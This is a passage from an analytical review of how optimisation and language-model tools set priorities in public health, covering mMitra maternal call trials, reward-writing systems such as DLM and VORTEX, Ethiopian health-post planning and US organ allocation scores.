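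This second comparison favoured finding a benefit. Some women may have started listening more because other things had made them more interested in their pregnancy, and such women would probably do better in a survey even if the call had no effect.

### *Beyond Listenership*

The same charity and many of the same researchers then ran a trial with clearer survey questions. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) studied 34,453 women who registered between October and December 2023. They divided the women into three cohorts by month of registration and split each cohort at random into two groups, balanced for stage of pregnancy and past listening. All the women received the recorded messages, but only one group in each cohort could receive calls.

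Between February and April 2024, the software selected women in the call group each week, and health workers telephoned them. The researchers also ran the software on the control group, and the women it would have selected form the comparison group.

| Stage | Call group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the software | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the health worker's call | 3,469 | No calls made |
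| Gave birth after the date of the call | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

The survey ran from June to October 2024, and the interviewers did not know which group each woman belonged to. Because the women who answered were not a random sample, the researchers matched each woman in the call group with a woman in the comparison group who was from the same cohort and whose Whittle index differed by less than 0.01. They reasoned that the index combines the facts about a woman that affect how much she is likely to benefit from a call.

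Listening rose by 3.6% in the call group and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group. The paper highlights three of the survey results.

| Survey question | Comparison group | Call group | Reported improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 28% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 9% | 0.008 |
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 22% | 0.098 |

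The improvements are percentages of the comparison group's score. Calculating from the scores gives 25% for calcium and 21% for iron, so the researchers probably worked from rounded figures. In absolute terms, about six more women in every hundred were taking calcium. If the calls caused this, it is a worthwhile gain for one short conversation.

### How strong are the three results?

The iron result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but *Beyond Listenership* lists it among the statistically significant improvements, and Verma and colleagues' 2026 review repeats the description. In the same survey, a smaller share of mothers in the call group said that a baby should be fed at night (96.2% against 98.2%, p = 0.103). If the iron result is evidence that the calls helped, this result is almost as good evidence that they did harm.

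Testing many questions also makes chance findings more likely. The paper gives the number of questions as 23, but describes 21 by type and lists results for 22. If the calls had no effect and the answers to those 22 were independent, there would be a 68% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 and a 30% chance of at least two. A simple correction divides the threshold by 22, which lowers it to 0.0023. None of the three results meets that threshold, and the paper does not mention a correction.

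The call group did no better on several related questions. Women in the two groups were about equally likely to have taken enough iron and calcium during pregnancy, and those in the call group were slightly less likely to know that iron pills prevent anaemia (43.1% against 45.7%). The calls might have had an effect only in the months after birth, when the researchers say women get little advice about supplements, but the other answers do not suggest that women's knowledge improved generally.

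The researchers interpret the birth-weight result as better knowledge, but the answers they list as correct are "It was 2.5" and "It was more than 2.5", presumably in kilograms. A mother who correctly reported 2.2 would apparently score zero. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew their baby's weight, so the 7-point difference seems to show that fewer babies in the call group were small. That would matter more than knowledge if the calls had caused it, but the groups might have differed from the start.

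### Women who answered the phone

The two groups in the survey may have differed from the start, because the call group includes only women who answered the health worker's call, while the comparison group also includes women who would not have answered.

Suppose the calls had no effect, and 30% of women who answer such calls took calcium, compared with 10% of those who do not. About 77% of the selected women answered, so the comparison group's rate would be 0.77 × 30 + 0.23 × 10, or about 25%. The call group's rate would be 30%, because it includes only women who answer. This difference in who was included could explain most of the observed difference in calcium use.

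The researchers say the restriction improves on the earlier trial, because including women who never received a call dilutes the effect. They rely on matching by index to keep the comparison fair. But the index predicts how much a woman's listening would change after a call, not whether she would answer the phone. The survey must have filtered out some women who rarely answer, but it probably left many in, since the response rates in the two groups were similar (47% and 45%).

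Boehmer and colleagues' method would keep everyone the software selected, whether or not she answered. Researchers can then allow for the dilution by dividing by the share who did:

$$\text{effect on women who answered}=\frac{\bar y_{\text{selected}}-\bar y_{\text{comparison}}}{0.77},$$

where $\bar y$ is a group's average survey score. This assumes that an unanswered call has no effect. In the example above, both groups would average 25%, so the estimated effect would correctly be zero.

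### The third cohort and the count of calls

All three highlighted results come from the first two cohorts. The researchers found no significant difference in the survey for the third cohort, which had 12,582 of the 34,453 women. They explain that these women already listened more, and that mMitra repeats its important advice, so a little extra listening taught them less. This is plausible, but it is weaker than a prediction would have been because they proposed it after seeing the result.

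If the explanation is right, it also counts against the reward. The software gives one point for every engaged week, whether the woman has missed most of the advice or heard it several times. A reward closer to the charity's aim might give more points for an engaged week when the woman has heard little so far. The software could then send a call to someone like Mother A, even though a call to Mother B would produce more listening.

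The paper is also inconsistent about how many calls health workers made. The text gives a total of about 12,000, but the stated rates of about 330 calls a week for eight weeks and 285 a week for three add up to roughly 3,500, which is close to the 3,469 women who answered. The larger figure may be left over from the report on the earlier trial, which also gives about 12,000. The mistake does not affect the survey results, but using 12,000 to work out the cost of each extra woman taking calcium would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of three.

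### Testing the ranking as well as the calls

A randomised trial is the most direct way to test a proxy. Women who listen a lot may look after themselves better anyway, so comparing them with women who listen little would not show whether listening improves health. Random assignment removes this difference between the groups, provided the researchers keep the groups intact until the trial ends.

Choosing the main question in advance would roughly halve the number of women researchers need to interview in a repeat trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in calcium use from 24.4% to 30.6%, they would need about 800 women in each group. If they again asked 22 questions and corrected for testing that many, they would need about 1,600 in each group. It would also help to measure haemoglobin directly in a sample of the women, since self-reports and clinic records in this population can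 differ widely. In Murthy and colleagues' trial, over 67% of women said they had taken calcium in pregnancy, but none of their cards showed that a clinic had prescribed or supplied it. The cards were often incomplete, so the women were not necessarily wrong.

*Beyond Listenership* compares calls from health workers with no such calls. Even if its results hold up, they would show that calling these women helped them, but not that the software picked the women whose health would benefit most. Testing that would require another group, with health workers calling the same number of women chosen at random or by expected health benefit. The researchers left out other ways of choosing because earlier trials had shown that theirs raised listening more.

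The researchers' later work with ARMMAN again relies on a measure of listening. Google's *Making every call count* describes a pilot with about 17,500 participants in Kilkari, another programme of recorded health messages. It reports that choosing better times to call raised the share of calls answered by up to 12% in some time slots.

### Sharing the calls more equally

Maximising total engagement can leave some groups of women with no calls at all, if others respond slightly better. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) proposes two objectives that take account of how engagement is distributed. Let $V_g(b_g)$ be the average reward in group g when it receives $b_g$ calls. The usual objective maximises the total over all women. The alternatives are

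$$\text{maximin: }\max\ \min_g V_g(b_g)\qquad\qquad\text{Nash welfare: }\max\ \prod_g V_g(b_g),$$

with the same limit on the total number of calls. Maximin, which the paper's summary calls minimax, raises the worst-off group as far as possible. Nash welfare multiplies the groups' results together, so a given gain counts for more in a group that has little.

Suppose two groups of equal size would each have 10 engaged weeks without any calls. A call adds 3 weeks in the first group and 1 in the second, and there are 10 calls to share.

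| Objective | Calls (first / second group) | Engaged weeks (first / second group) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total engagement | 10 / 0 | 40 / 10 | 50 |
| Nash welfare | 8 / 2 | 34 / 12 | 46 |
| Maximin | 3 / 7 | 19 / 17 | 36 |

Using Nash welfare lowers the total by 8% and gets the second group some calls, while maximin lowers it by 28% and makes the groups nearly equal. In the paper's own simulation of a maternal-health programme, the loss was smaller, at most 15% for either objective, and both made outcomes two to four times more equal by the Gini index.

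Maximin can be wasteful when some groups hardly respond to calls, because it keeps assigning calls to them as long as they are worst off. Nash welfare moves calls to groups that gain more, but its basic form favours small groups, so the researchers had to correct for group size.

Other researchers guarantee access to help instead of guaranteeing results. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, give every person a minimum chance of selection at each step. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, also add fairness constraints. Both report that the total falls only a little. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* objects that equal access can send help to people who would do well without it, while others need more than an equal share to reach the same result.

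If ARMMAN adopted one of these objectives with the present reward, the software would share out weeks of listening more equally. Health might still remain unequal, for example if women in one district had no clinic to visit when a message advised them to see a doctor. The charity would also have to decide which groups to compare. It deliberately does not record caste or religion, so the software could not balance calls between those groups, and nobody can check from the records whether the software already favours some of them.

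## Health programmes that turn experts' words into objectives

ARMMAN preferred to prioritise women with less education and income, but only a programmer could add that preference to the software's reward. Several of the same researchers have since built tools in which a health worker types a priority in ordinary words and a language model turns it into a new objective.

Kong and colleagues describe a general pattern in which a language model translates a planner's request into a change to the reward or a hard limit, and an ordinary optimiser then computes the policy. A planner might ask for upgrades to health posts in rural districts where many women give birth at home. A hard limit might rule out visits to a certain village. The translation adds a step between intention and decision, where a mistake can be as hard to notice as a bad proxy.

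### From a sentence to a policy

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to ARMMAN's calls. The model works in five steps.

1. A health worker types a request, for instance to "slightly focus" on the women with the lowest incomes. The program adds a list of 43 facts recorded about each woman and some instructions for writing code.
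2. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, writes two candidate rewards, each a single line of code.
3. The program trains a calling policy on each reward and runs it on simulated women.
4. The program summarises each run in percentages: how much of all the engagement came from each age group, income bracket, language and so on.
5. The language model reads the summaries, picks the reward that seems to fit the request best, and uses it as an example when it writes the next pair.

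In one sample run, the request was to favour the oldest women. One candidate objective gave extra reward to the three oldest age groups, and the other to the two oldest. The language model chose the second because the oldest group produced 31.7% of the engaged weeks under it, compared with 28.2% under the first.

The summary leaves out total listening. If a reward halved listening in every group, the percentages would stay the same, and the language model could not detect the drop from the summary.

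### What one line of code does to a ranking

Behari and colleagues wrote their own reward for each request, to compare with the language model's. For a slight focus on the lowest incomes, they wrote:

```
state * 0.1 + 2 * state * agent_feats[36]
```

Here `state` is 1 in a week when the woman is engaged and 0 otherwise. `agent_feats[36]` is 1 if her income is between 0 and 5,000 rupees and 0 otherwise. An engaged week is therefore worth 2.1 points for a woman in that bracket and 0.1 for anyone else.

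A woman's Whittle index rises in proportion to the value placed on an engaged week. Mothers A and B, the two invented women who competed for a call in the mMitra example, had indices of 0.55 and 0.96. Suppose a third woman, Mother C, rarely responds to calls and has an index of 0.10, and that A and C are in the lowest income bracket.

| Reward | A | B | C | Order of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `state` (the usual reward) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.10 | B, A, C |
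| `state + 0.2 * state * agent_feats[36]` | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.12 | B, A, C |
| `state * 0.1 + 2 * state * agent_feats[36]` | 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.21 | A, C, B |
| `state + 3 * agent_feats[36]` | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.10 | B, A, C |

The second reward makes a low-income woman's engaged week worth 20% more, which is a fair reading of "slightly", and the mothers stay in the same order. The researchers' own reward makes it worth 21 times as much, which puts Mother C ahead of Mother B, although a call to B would produce almost ten times as much listening. Mother A also moves ahead of B, and it is unclear from the word "slightly" whether she should.

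The last reward does not help low-income women, although it appears to favour them. It gives A and C three extra points every week whether or not they are engaged, so calling them does not affect those points and the ranking stays the same. This mistake is easy to make. Kong and colleagues show how to translate a priority using a reward of this form, which adds three points for women with little education. They may have simplified it for print, but a program that ran it as written would call the same women as it would without the extra points.

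### Scores against the researchers' rewards

To test a generated reward, Behari and colleagues trained one policy on it and another on their own reward, then judged both by their own reward:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R_{\text{generated}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{researchers}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the policy did no better than choosing women at random, and 1 means it did as well as the policy trained on the researchers' reward. The researchers tried 16 requests, simulating 48 women at a time from the records of 7,668 mothers. The usual reward averaged 0.57, the language model's first rewards averaged 0.85, and its revised rewards averaged 0.92. Revision significantly improved the score for eight of the requests, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.92 for one, a focus on the youngest and oldest women.

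| Request, shortened | Women the researchers' reward favours | Usual reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest incomes | Income of 0–5,000 rupees | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Low education | Illiterate | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Likely to work early and late | Prefer calls at 8:30–10:30am or 12:30–3:30pm | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Technical challenges in reaching the phone | Husband or family owns the phone | 0.64 | 0.92 |

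The language model usually wrote a reward that worked much like the researchers' version. Some of this agreement may come from the prompt. The sample prompt that Behari and colleagues publish includes a worked example about older, richer women. The example uses the weights 0.1 and 2, as do all the researchers' own rewards, and some of the generated rewards reuse these weights.

The researchers' rewards are also debatable interpretations of the requests. Someone who works early and late might well want a call at lunchtime, but it is less clear why they would want one at nine in the morning. A language model that chose different hours would lose points even if every health worker agreed with its choice.

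The labels in the data can also mislead. In these tests, "oldest" means aged 51 to 60, and that group produced more than a quarter of the engagement in the sample run. The label is probably wrong, because the programme is for pregnant women and new mothers. Nobody would discover this from the code, but a health worker who saw the percentages might notice the error.

Behari and colleagues also prove that a language model could in principle find good weights by trial and error. They assume that the model can already identify which facts about the women matter, and that it never chooses results from weights further from the right ones over results from closer ones. They do not show that Gemini meets either condition.

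### An ambiguous request

The request about technical challenges was deliberately vague. The language model had to infer which women might be hard to reach by phone and give them a slight preference. The researchers had in mind women who rely on their husband's or family's phone.

In the published example, the language model's first objective favoured women who were illiterate, whose husband owned the phone, or who preferred evening calls. The revised objective favoured women whose husband owned the phone and who had registered through one of three kinds of organisation. Those three kinds accounted for all the engagement in the sample run, so the second condition probably excludes nobody. The main fault is that women who share a family phone get no priority.

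Over many runs, only 6% of the facts in the revised rewards matched those the researchers had used, yet the average score was 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the language model may have found other facts that correlate with phone ownership. Overlap is also an imperfect measure. When the request plainly asked for women who do not own a phone, the overlap was only 11% but the score was 0.97, perhaps because the language model wrote "not owned by the woman" where the researchers wrote "owned by the husband or family".

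A high score can therefore hide a misreading that matters to the women it leaves out. Newer language models would make fewer coding errors, but a health worker would still have to clarify whether a request referred to shared phones, poor signal or wrong numbers. The Decision-Language Model never prompts for clarification, because the first sentence is the only input it needs from a person. Behari and colleagues say that health experts should monitor the results and step in when a request is unclear.

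### A screen that shows who gains and who loses

In *PRIORITY2REWARD*, Verma, Nguyen and colleagues give health workers a way to do this monitoring. The worker types a preference, such as priority for low-income and older women, into a dashboard. The program generates four rewards, runs ten simulations to estimate each one's effects, and displays the rewards it selects.

Each reward comes with two sets of charts. One shows how calls would be divided among groups of women by income, age, education and other characteristics, and the other shows how engagement would be divided. Both include the results under the usual reward, so the worker can see which groups would gain or lose. The worker can also open a chart for more detail.

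A worker can use this screen without understanding the code. If a reward overlooked women who share a family phone, the bar for those women would hardly grow. If it contained the error that adds the same points every week, no bar would move. But the charts need to show total listening as well as each group's share, or the worker too would miss a general fall in listening.

The original method was too slow for someone waiting at a screen. Verma and colleagues made it about five times faster by replacing the policy training with the Whittle index and reusing stored indices when two rewards gave a woman the same points. The demonstration covers 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week.

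All of this is a simulation based on past records. The paper reports no sessions in which health workers tried the screen. Behari and colleagues tested the Decision-Language Model only in simulation and only in English, and they say ARMMAN has not used it to assign calls.

### Goals stated for groups of women

For a manager who has seen last month's calls, saying which groups should have had more may be easier than describing a priority from scratch. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) start from such instructions in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from examples of good decisions to a reward that would explain them.

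The project began with interviews at ARMMAN, where the researchers learned that the software gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk. ARMMAN scores risk by giving one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone, and has found that the score correlates strongly with later health. The instruction was to move calls from women with 0 or 1 points to women with 2 or 3.

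No manager could write out the right calls for thousands of women, so the program, called WHIRL, creates the examples. It takes the record of the past ten weeks and reassigns calls from randomly chosen low-risk women to randomly chosen high-risk women. It then adjusts each woman's reward to make the edited record as likely as possible:

$$\max_{R}\ \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\log P(a_{i,t}\mid s_t,R).$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ records whether woman i gets a call in week t of the edited record, and P is the probability that the software would make the same decision under the rewards R. Finally, WHIRL simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards. The manager can accept the change or give another instruction.

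Jain and colleagues compared WHIRL's rewards with a reward they wrote by hand, using records of 2,127 women, with 71 calls a week. The handwritten reward gave low-risk women 0.3 points whether or not they were engaged, so that calling them would not increase the reward, and gave high-risk women 1 point when engaged. In simulation, it left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of getting a call, presumably because the software kept choosing those among them who were most likely to respond. Under WHIRL's rewards, only 7 had no chance.

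The even spread comes from the random reassignment, which treats all high-risk women as equally deserving. The manager had not asked for an even spread. Treating the women equally is a sensible default, but a manager who cared most about first pregnancies, for example, would have to say so.

Large changes in calls produced small changes in listening. When one instruction redirected calls, calls to women with less education rose by 25% and their listening by 0.4%, while calls to women without their own phone rose by 54% and their listening by 1%. ARMMAN can call only about 3% of these women each week, so even a big shift in calls hardly changes a group's average listening.

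Because messages repeat, the aim in another test was for women to hear varied content rather than every message. The reward depended on whether a woman had heard each of the last three messages. The instruction was to move calls towards women who had heard none of the three, or only the first or second, and away from women who had heard the first two but missed the latest. Calls to this last group increased instead. If these women missed one more message, they would join a group the manager wanted to help, so the software was probably acting early to prevent that. A manager might be pleased or might consider this a failure to follow instructions, so it makes sense to show managers the simulated results before changing anybody's calls.

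### Unreliable labels and competing priorities

The Decision-Language Model needs a powerful language model and a new set of simulations for every request. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, train a small open model to write rewards directly, which is cheaper and lets a charity keep sensitive data on its own computers. The model learns from pairs of rewards, each labelled with the one that better fits a request.

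Such labels are unreliable because requests are vague and the effects of a reward are hard to judge. If a judge prefers the first reward in a share q of repeated questions, the method, called DPO-PRO, allows the true share to lie anywhere in the range

$$q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

and trains against the worst case. The designers choose ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a share of 50% becomes a range from 34% to 66%, while 90% becomes a range from about 81% to 99%. The model therefore learns more cautiously from close calls.

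With extra errors added to the labels, the best version of DPO-PRO scored 5,905 points on Behari and colleagues' rewards, and ordinary training scored 5,707. The Decision-Language Model scored 6,073. DPO-PRO and ordinary training both did better with the extra errors than without them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels were already noisy and that the added errors kept the models from learning false patterns.

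Another language model, GPT-4o mini, supplied all the labels instead of a person, so the experiment tests robustness to that model's inconsistency. Even the cautious version sometimes went beyond the request. For example, when the request was to prefer young and elderly women, its reward also added points for low education.

Competing priorities are a different problem, because each request may be clear. Kong and colleagues propose showing the user a few plans based on different interpretations or weights. If one health worker wants more calls for poor women and another wants more for older women, the program could present a plan favouring each group and a third that divides the extra calls between them. This makes the trade-off visible, but the charity still has to decide who chooses the plan.

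### Adding a preference to the original reward

The Decision-Language Model writes a whole new reward for each request. A loosely worded sentence can therefore discard an objective that an organisation has spent years refining. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, keep the original reward and add a bonus to it:

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,z)=r_{\text{original}}(s,a)+b(z)\,a.$$

Here z stands for the woman's recorded characteristics, and a is 1 if she gets a call. The language model sets the bonus b for each characteristic. Because the bonus depends on the call, it can change the ranking. After each round, the program calculates how much the original reward and the favoured group's share of calls have changed, and adds a description of both changes in words to the next prompt. The prompt therefore includes how much favouring a group reduces the original reward, which the percentages in the Decision-Language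 Model do not show.

Xiong and Tambe prove that this process ends at a Pareto-optimal policy, which means that no other policy does better on the original reward or the preference without doing worse on the other. That is weaker protection than it sounds. Suppose the preference is for as many calls as possible to poor women, and the choice is among three plans:

| Plan | Engaged weeks | Calls to poor women |
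|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 990 | 50% |
| 3 | 600 | 100% |

All three are Pareto-optimal. The theorem would allow VORTEX to stop at the third, which loses 40% of the engaged weeks.

The proof also has demanding conditions. The optimiser must find the best policy for every reward, but the usual methods for this problem are shortcuts that may not. The measure of how far a policy departs from the preference must be convex, which common measures are. The language model's suggestions must reflect one implicit trade-off between the two goals and, apart from a limited error, point in the right direction on average.

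A published log casts some doubt on the last condition. The request was to favour older mothers, with a target of giving them 50% of calls. After the first round they received 53.3%, already above the target, but the feedback recommended a larger bonus to reach 50%. The language model left the bonus unchanged, so the error did no harm.

In that run, the older mothers' share rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, and the original reward fell by only 0.7%. This result is probably due in part to the prompt, which includes the 50% target and an instruction to keep the bonuses small, at around 0.02 points. A health worker who asked for a slight preference would have given neither number.

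Xiong and Tambe's main simulation has 800 mothers, half of them with low incomes, and 400 calls a week. Low-income mothers got 22% of the calls under the original reward and 75% when the request was to prefer them slightly. Every preference reduced the original reward. Over five rounds, VORTEX's total stayed fairly steady after an initial drop, whereas the Decision-Language Model's fell sharply during its run. This supports adding to a reward instead of replacing it, at least in simulation.

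### A minimum level of coverage in Ethiopia

Another way to protect an objective is to set a minimum level for it. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading some rural health posts so they can offer services such as care during and after childbirth, but it can afford only a few each year. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute on a method for choosing which posts to upgrade, called LEG ("Large language model and Extended Greedy").

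The objective is population coverage, the number of people who live within two hours' walk of an upgraded post. A "greedy" method repeatedly picks the site that adds the most people to those already covered. Because the areas around posts overlap, each new post tends to add fewer people. Mathematicians have shown that, for problems of this kind, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

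Officials also have advice that the formula leaves out, for instance about difficult terrain or districts with poor health. In LEG, a language model reads the advice and proposes how many upgrades each district should get. The greedy method then picks the exact sites, and the language model revises its proposal over several rounds, changing at most two upgrades in each.

Two settings limit how much coverage the advice can cost. The first, α, is the share of upgrades for which coverage has protection. For those upgrades, the program accepts a site in a recommended district only if it adds at least β times as many people as the best site anywhere. For the rest, it follows the advice. If S is the final set of sites, f(S) its coverage and S* the best possible set, then

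$$f(S)\ \ge\ \left(1-e^{-\alpha\beta}\right)f(S^{*}).$$

| α | β | Guaranteed share of the best coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| 0 | Any | 0% |

In the paper's worked example, β is 0.5. The best site anywhere would add 10 units of coverage, and the best site in the recommended district would add 4. Since 4 is less than half of 10, the program overrides the advice. It then follows the advice for the next two upgrades, choosing sites that add 4 and 3 units, although a site elsewhere would add 8.

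The guarantee is much firmer than VORTEX's because it needs no assumptions about the language model. It requires only that an extra post never reduces coverage and adds less when there are already more posts, and coverage as defined here always meets both conditions. A version for budgets that arrive year by year guarantees the same minimum, measured against the best plan for the total budget, provided all candidate sites stay available. But the guarantee applies to calculated coverage, so fewer people may be within reach than the plan predicts if the population figures or walking times are wrong.

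### Advice from a language model

Trabelsi and colleagues tested LEG on population data from the Afar, Somali and Benishangul Gumuz regions. As intended, higher values of α generally gave more coverage and less agreement with the advice, but in Afar, raising α from 0 to 0.25 brought little benefit. Feedback in words led to closer agreement with the advice than feedback in numbers, but to slightly lower coverage.

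Gemini, not the ministry, wrote the 20 sentences of advice. The researchers had it include contradictions to imitate disagreement among experts. Gemini also wrote the formula that scored how well each plan followed the advice. A good score therefore means that one Gemini model's output fit another Gemini model's simulation of what an expert might want.

Trabelsi and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback with α set to 0. They report that every plan met the guarantee, but when α is 0 the guaranteed minimum is zero, so any plan would have met it.

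The group's other tool for the ministry, the Health Access Resource Planner (HARP), addresses fairness between districts. According to Kong and colleagues, it keeps each district's share of the upgrades in line with set targets as the plan proceeds, even when later years' funding is unknown. Districts therefore don't have to wait for a final year that may never be funded. The guarantee covers how upgrades are shared out, so officials still have to set the targets.

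Kong and colleagues refer to "deployments" in Afar and Somali, but Trabelsi and colleagues report only experiments on data from those regions. They write that expert judgement and negotiation still dominate the final decisions about upgrades.

Coverage is also a proxy, since a woman who lives within two hours' walk of a post may still give birth at home, and a post in a district with very poor health may do more good than one that reaches more people. Trabelsi and colleagues defend the loss of coverage on these grounds. If they are right, some of the officials' advice corrects the objective, and the guaranteed minimum limits helpful advice as well as harmful advice. Choosing α then means deciding how far to trust the formula when it conflicts with what the officials advise.

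### Testing with the people who make the requests

No health worker or official in these experiments stated a priority and then judged whether the resulting policy was what they meant. Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the Decision-Language Model scored highest on the researchers' rewards. But GPT-4o mini chose the Decision-Language Model's policies only 25% of the time when comparing them with reference policies based on rewards that a language model had preferred. Neither result shows which policy ARMMAN's staff would have picked.

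A direct test would not be expensive. Health workers could write down a priority and say roughly how they expect the calls to change. They would then see the results of several rewards without knowing the source of each: the usual reward, one written by a programmer after talking to them, and one from the language model. Some rewards should contain a deliberate mistake, such as leaving out women who share a family phone, to test whether the charts help workers notice it. If workers often changed their request after seeing the results, it would mean that the priority they first wrote down was a poor guide to what they wanted.

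Even a perfect translation of an expert's words into an objective could use only what the simulation contains. Each of the tools for ARMMAN changes how much a week of listening counts for different women. A health worker can ask for more listening among the poorest mothers, but not for more of them to take calcium after the birth, because the simulation includes the mothers' listening histories and nothing about their health.

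## US lung and heart transplants: asking people what the system should achieve

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people directly which results they wanted from US heart transplants, including the kind of health outcomes that ARMMAN's tools left out. Participants weighed years of life against deaths on the waiting list and fairness between groups. A program then searched for the policy that best achieved what the participants wanted.

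American transplant committees have mostly asked the public which kind of patient should come first, rather than what the system should achieve. The answers helped shape the score that now ranks patients for donated lungs, and until July 2025 a committee was preparing a similar score for hearts.

### One score in place of many categories

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for allocating organs. Its current heart rules sort adults into 68 tiers by medical status, blood type and distance from the donor, and rank patients within a tier by waiting time. Because the boundaries between tiers are sharp, a status 4 patient 249 nautical miles from the donor ranks above a more urgent status 3 patient at 251 miles.

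In 2018 OPTN's board decided to replace such categories, for every organ, with "continuous distribution". Each patient gets a score for each organ offer,

$$\text{score}=\sum_j w_j\,r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is a rating from 0 to 1 on attribute j, such as urgency or distance, and $w_j$ is the number of points the attribute is worth. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. OPTN has used this method for lungs since March 2023.

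The ratings matter as much as the weights. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the urgency rating as

$$r=\frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24},$$

where d is the number of days the patient would be expected to live in the next year without a transplant. Someone expected to live the whole year gets 0, and someone expected to live half of it gets only 0.17. Most of the points go to people very close to death. The rating for survival after a transplant is a straight line instead, and stops counting after five years, as the UK's liver score does.

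### Turning comparisons into weights

OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty published in 1977, to find out how much each attribute should count. Participants see two attributes at a time, choose the more important one and rate how much more important it is, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a participant says that urgency is twice as important as being a child and six times as important as being near the donor, and that being a child is five times as important as being near the donor. Each number in the table is the importance of the row's attribute relative to the column's.

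| | Urgency | Child | Near donor | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 58% |
| Child | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 34% |
| Near donor | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 8% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, and dividing each mean by the sum of the means gives the weights. This participant's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as being a child, and being a child is five times as important as being near, then urgency should be ten times as important as being near, but the participant said six. The calculated weights give a ratio of about seven.

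In *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Alcorn (2020) reports the results of the lung exercise, which 196 people completed in about eight minutes each. The table compares their weights with the lung committee's, those inferred from decisions under the old policy, and those OPTN adopted.

| Attribute | Old policy (inferred) | Participants | Committee | Adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
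| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Biologically hard to match | 5% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | – | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Near the donor | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The committee's published figures add up to only 91%.)

The 81% weight for distance is so high because the range runs from a patient at the donor's hospital to one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over a shorter range, the weight would have been much smaller. A weight means little unless people know the range it covers, and a participant deciding whether distance matters more than age may be thinking of fifty miles or two thousand.

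### Looking at the results before choosing

The committee did not simply adopt the participants' weights. According to Valapour, it wanted further analysis of how different weights on urgency, survival after transplant and placement efficiency (which depends mostly on distance) would affect patients. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) describes how analysts helped, and gives an example where more weight on urgency, or less on proximity and being a child, could have put a different patient first.

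The analysts combined simulation with optimisation so that committee members could choose a result and see which weights would produce it. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) gives the weight for children as an example. The analysis predicted that with a weight of 20%, children would receive transplants at the rate the committee wanted. Raising the weight further would have made little difference, presumably because children would already have been near the top of most lists.

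Simulations can also miss an effect. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha writes that the transplant rate for patients with blood type O fell unexpectedly soon after the new score took effect. These patients can usually accept organs only from type O donors, whose organs suit almost everybody, and the new score had dropped the priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor. OPTN changed the blood-type points in September 2023.

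### Means and ends

Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking which patients should come first, because it mixes up what people want with how to achieve it. A participant who wants as few deaths as possible might reasonably answer that urgency matters most. But whether prioritising urgent patients prevents the most deaths depends on how long they live after surgery, how quickly the others deteriorate and when the next heart becomes available. The participant has to guess all this, so the weight they give to urgency reflects those guesses as well as their values.

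These preferences are decision-level, since they concern who should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues propose asking people for outcome-level preferences instead, which concern what the whole system should achieve, and letting a program work out which patients to choose. They credit the distinction between means and ends to earlier work on kidney exchange by Dickerson and Sandholm.

OPTN's own heart exercise in early 2024 shows that decision-level answers can be hard to interpret. Across 702 responses, urgency received 37.4% of the weight, being a child 23.7%, having once donated an organ 14.1%, and good outcomes after transplant about 6%. Messick reports that the low weight on outcomes surprised the committee, whose members had described survival after transplant as perhaps the most important factor they consider for each patient. The weights alone don't show whether participants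 cared little about how long recipients live or assumed that doctors list only patients who are likely to do well.

### Narrowing down a person's weights

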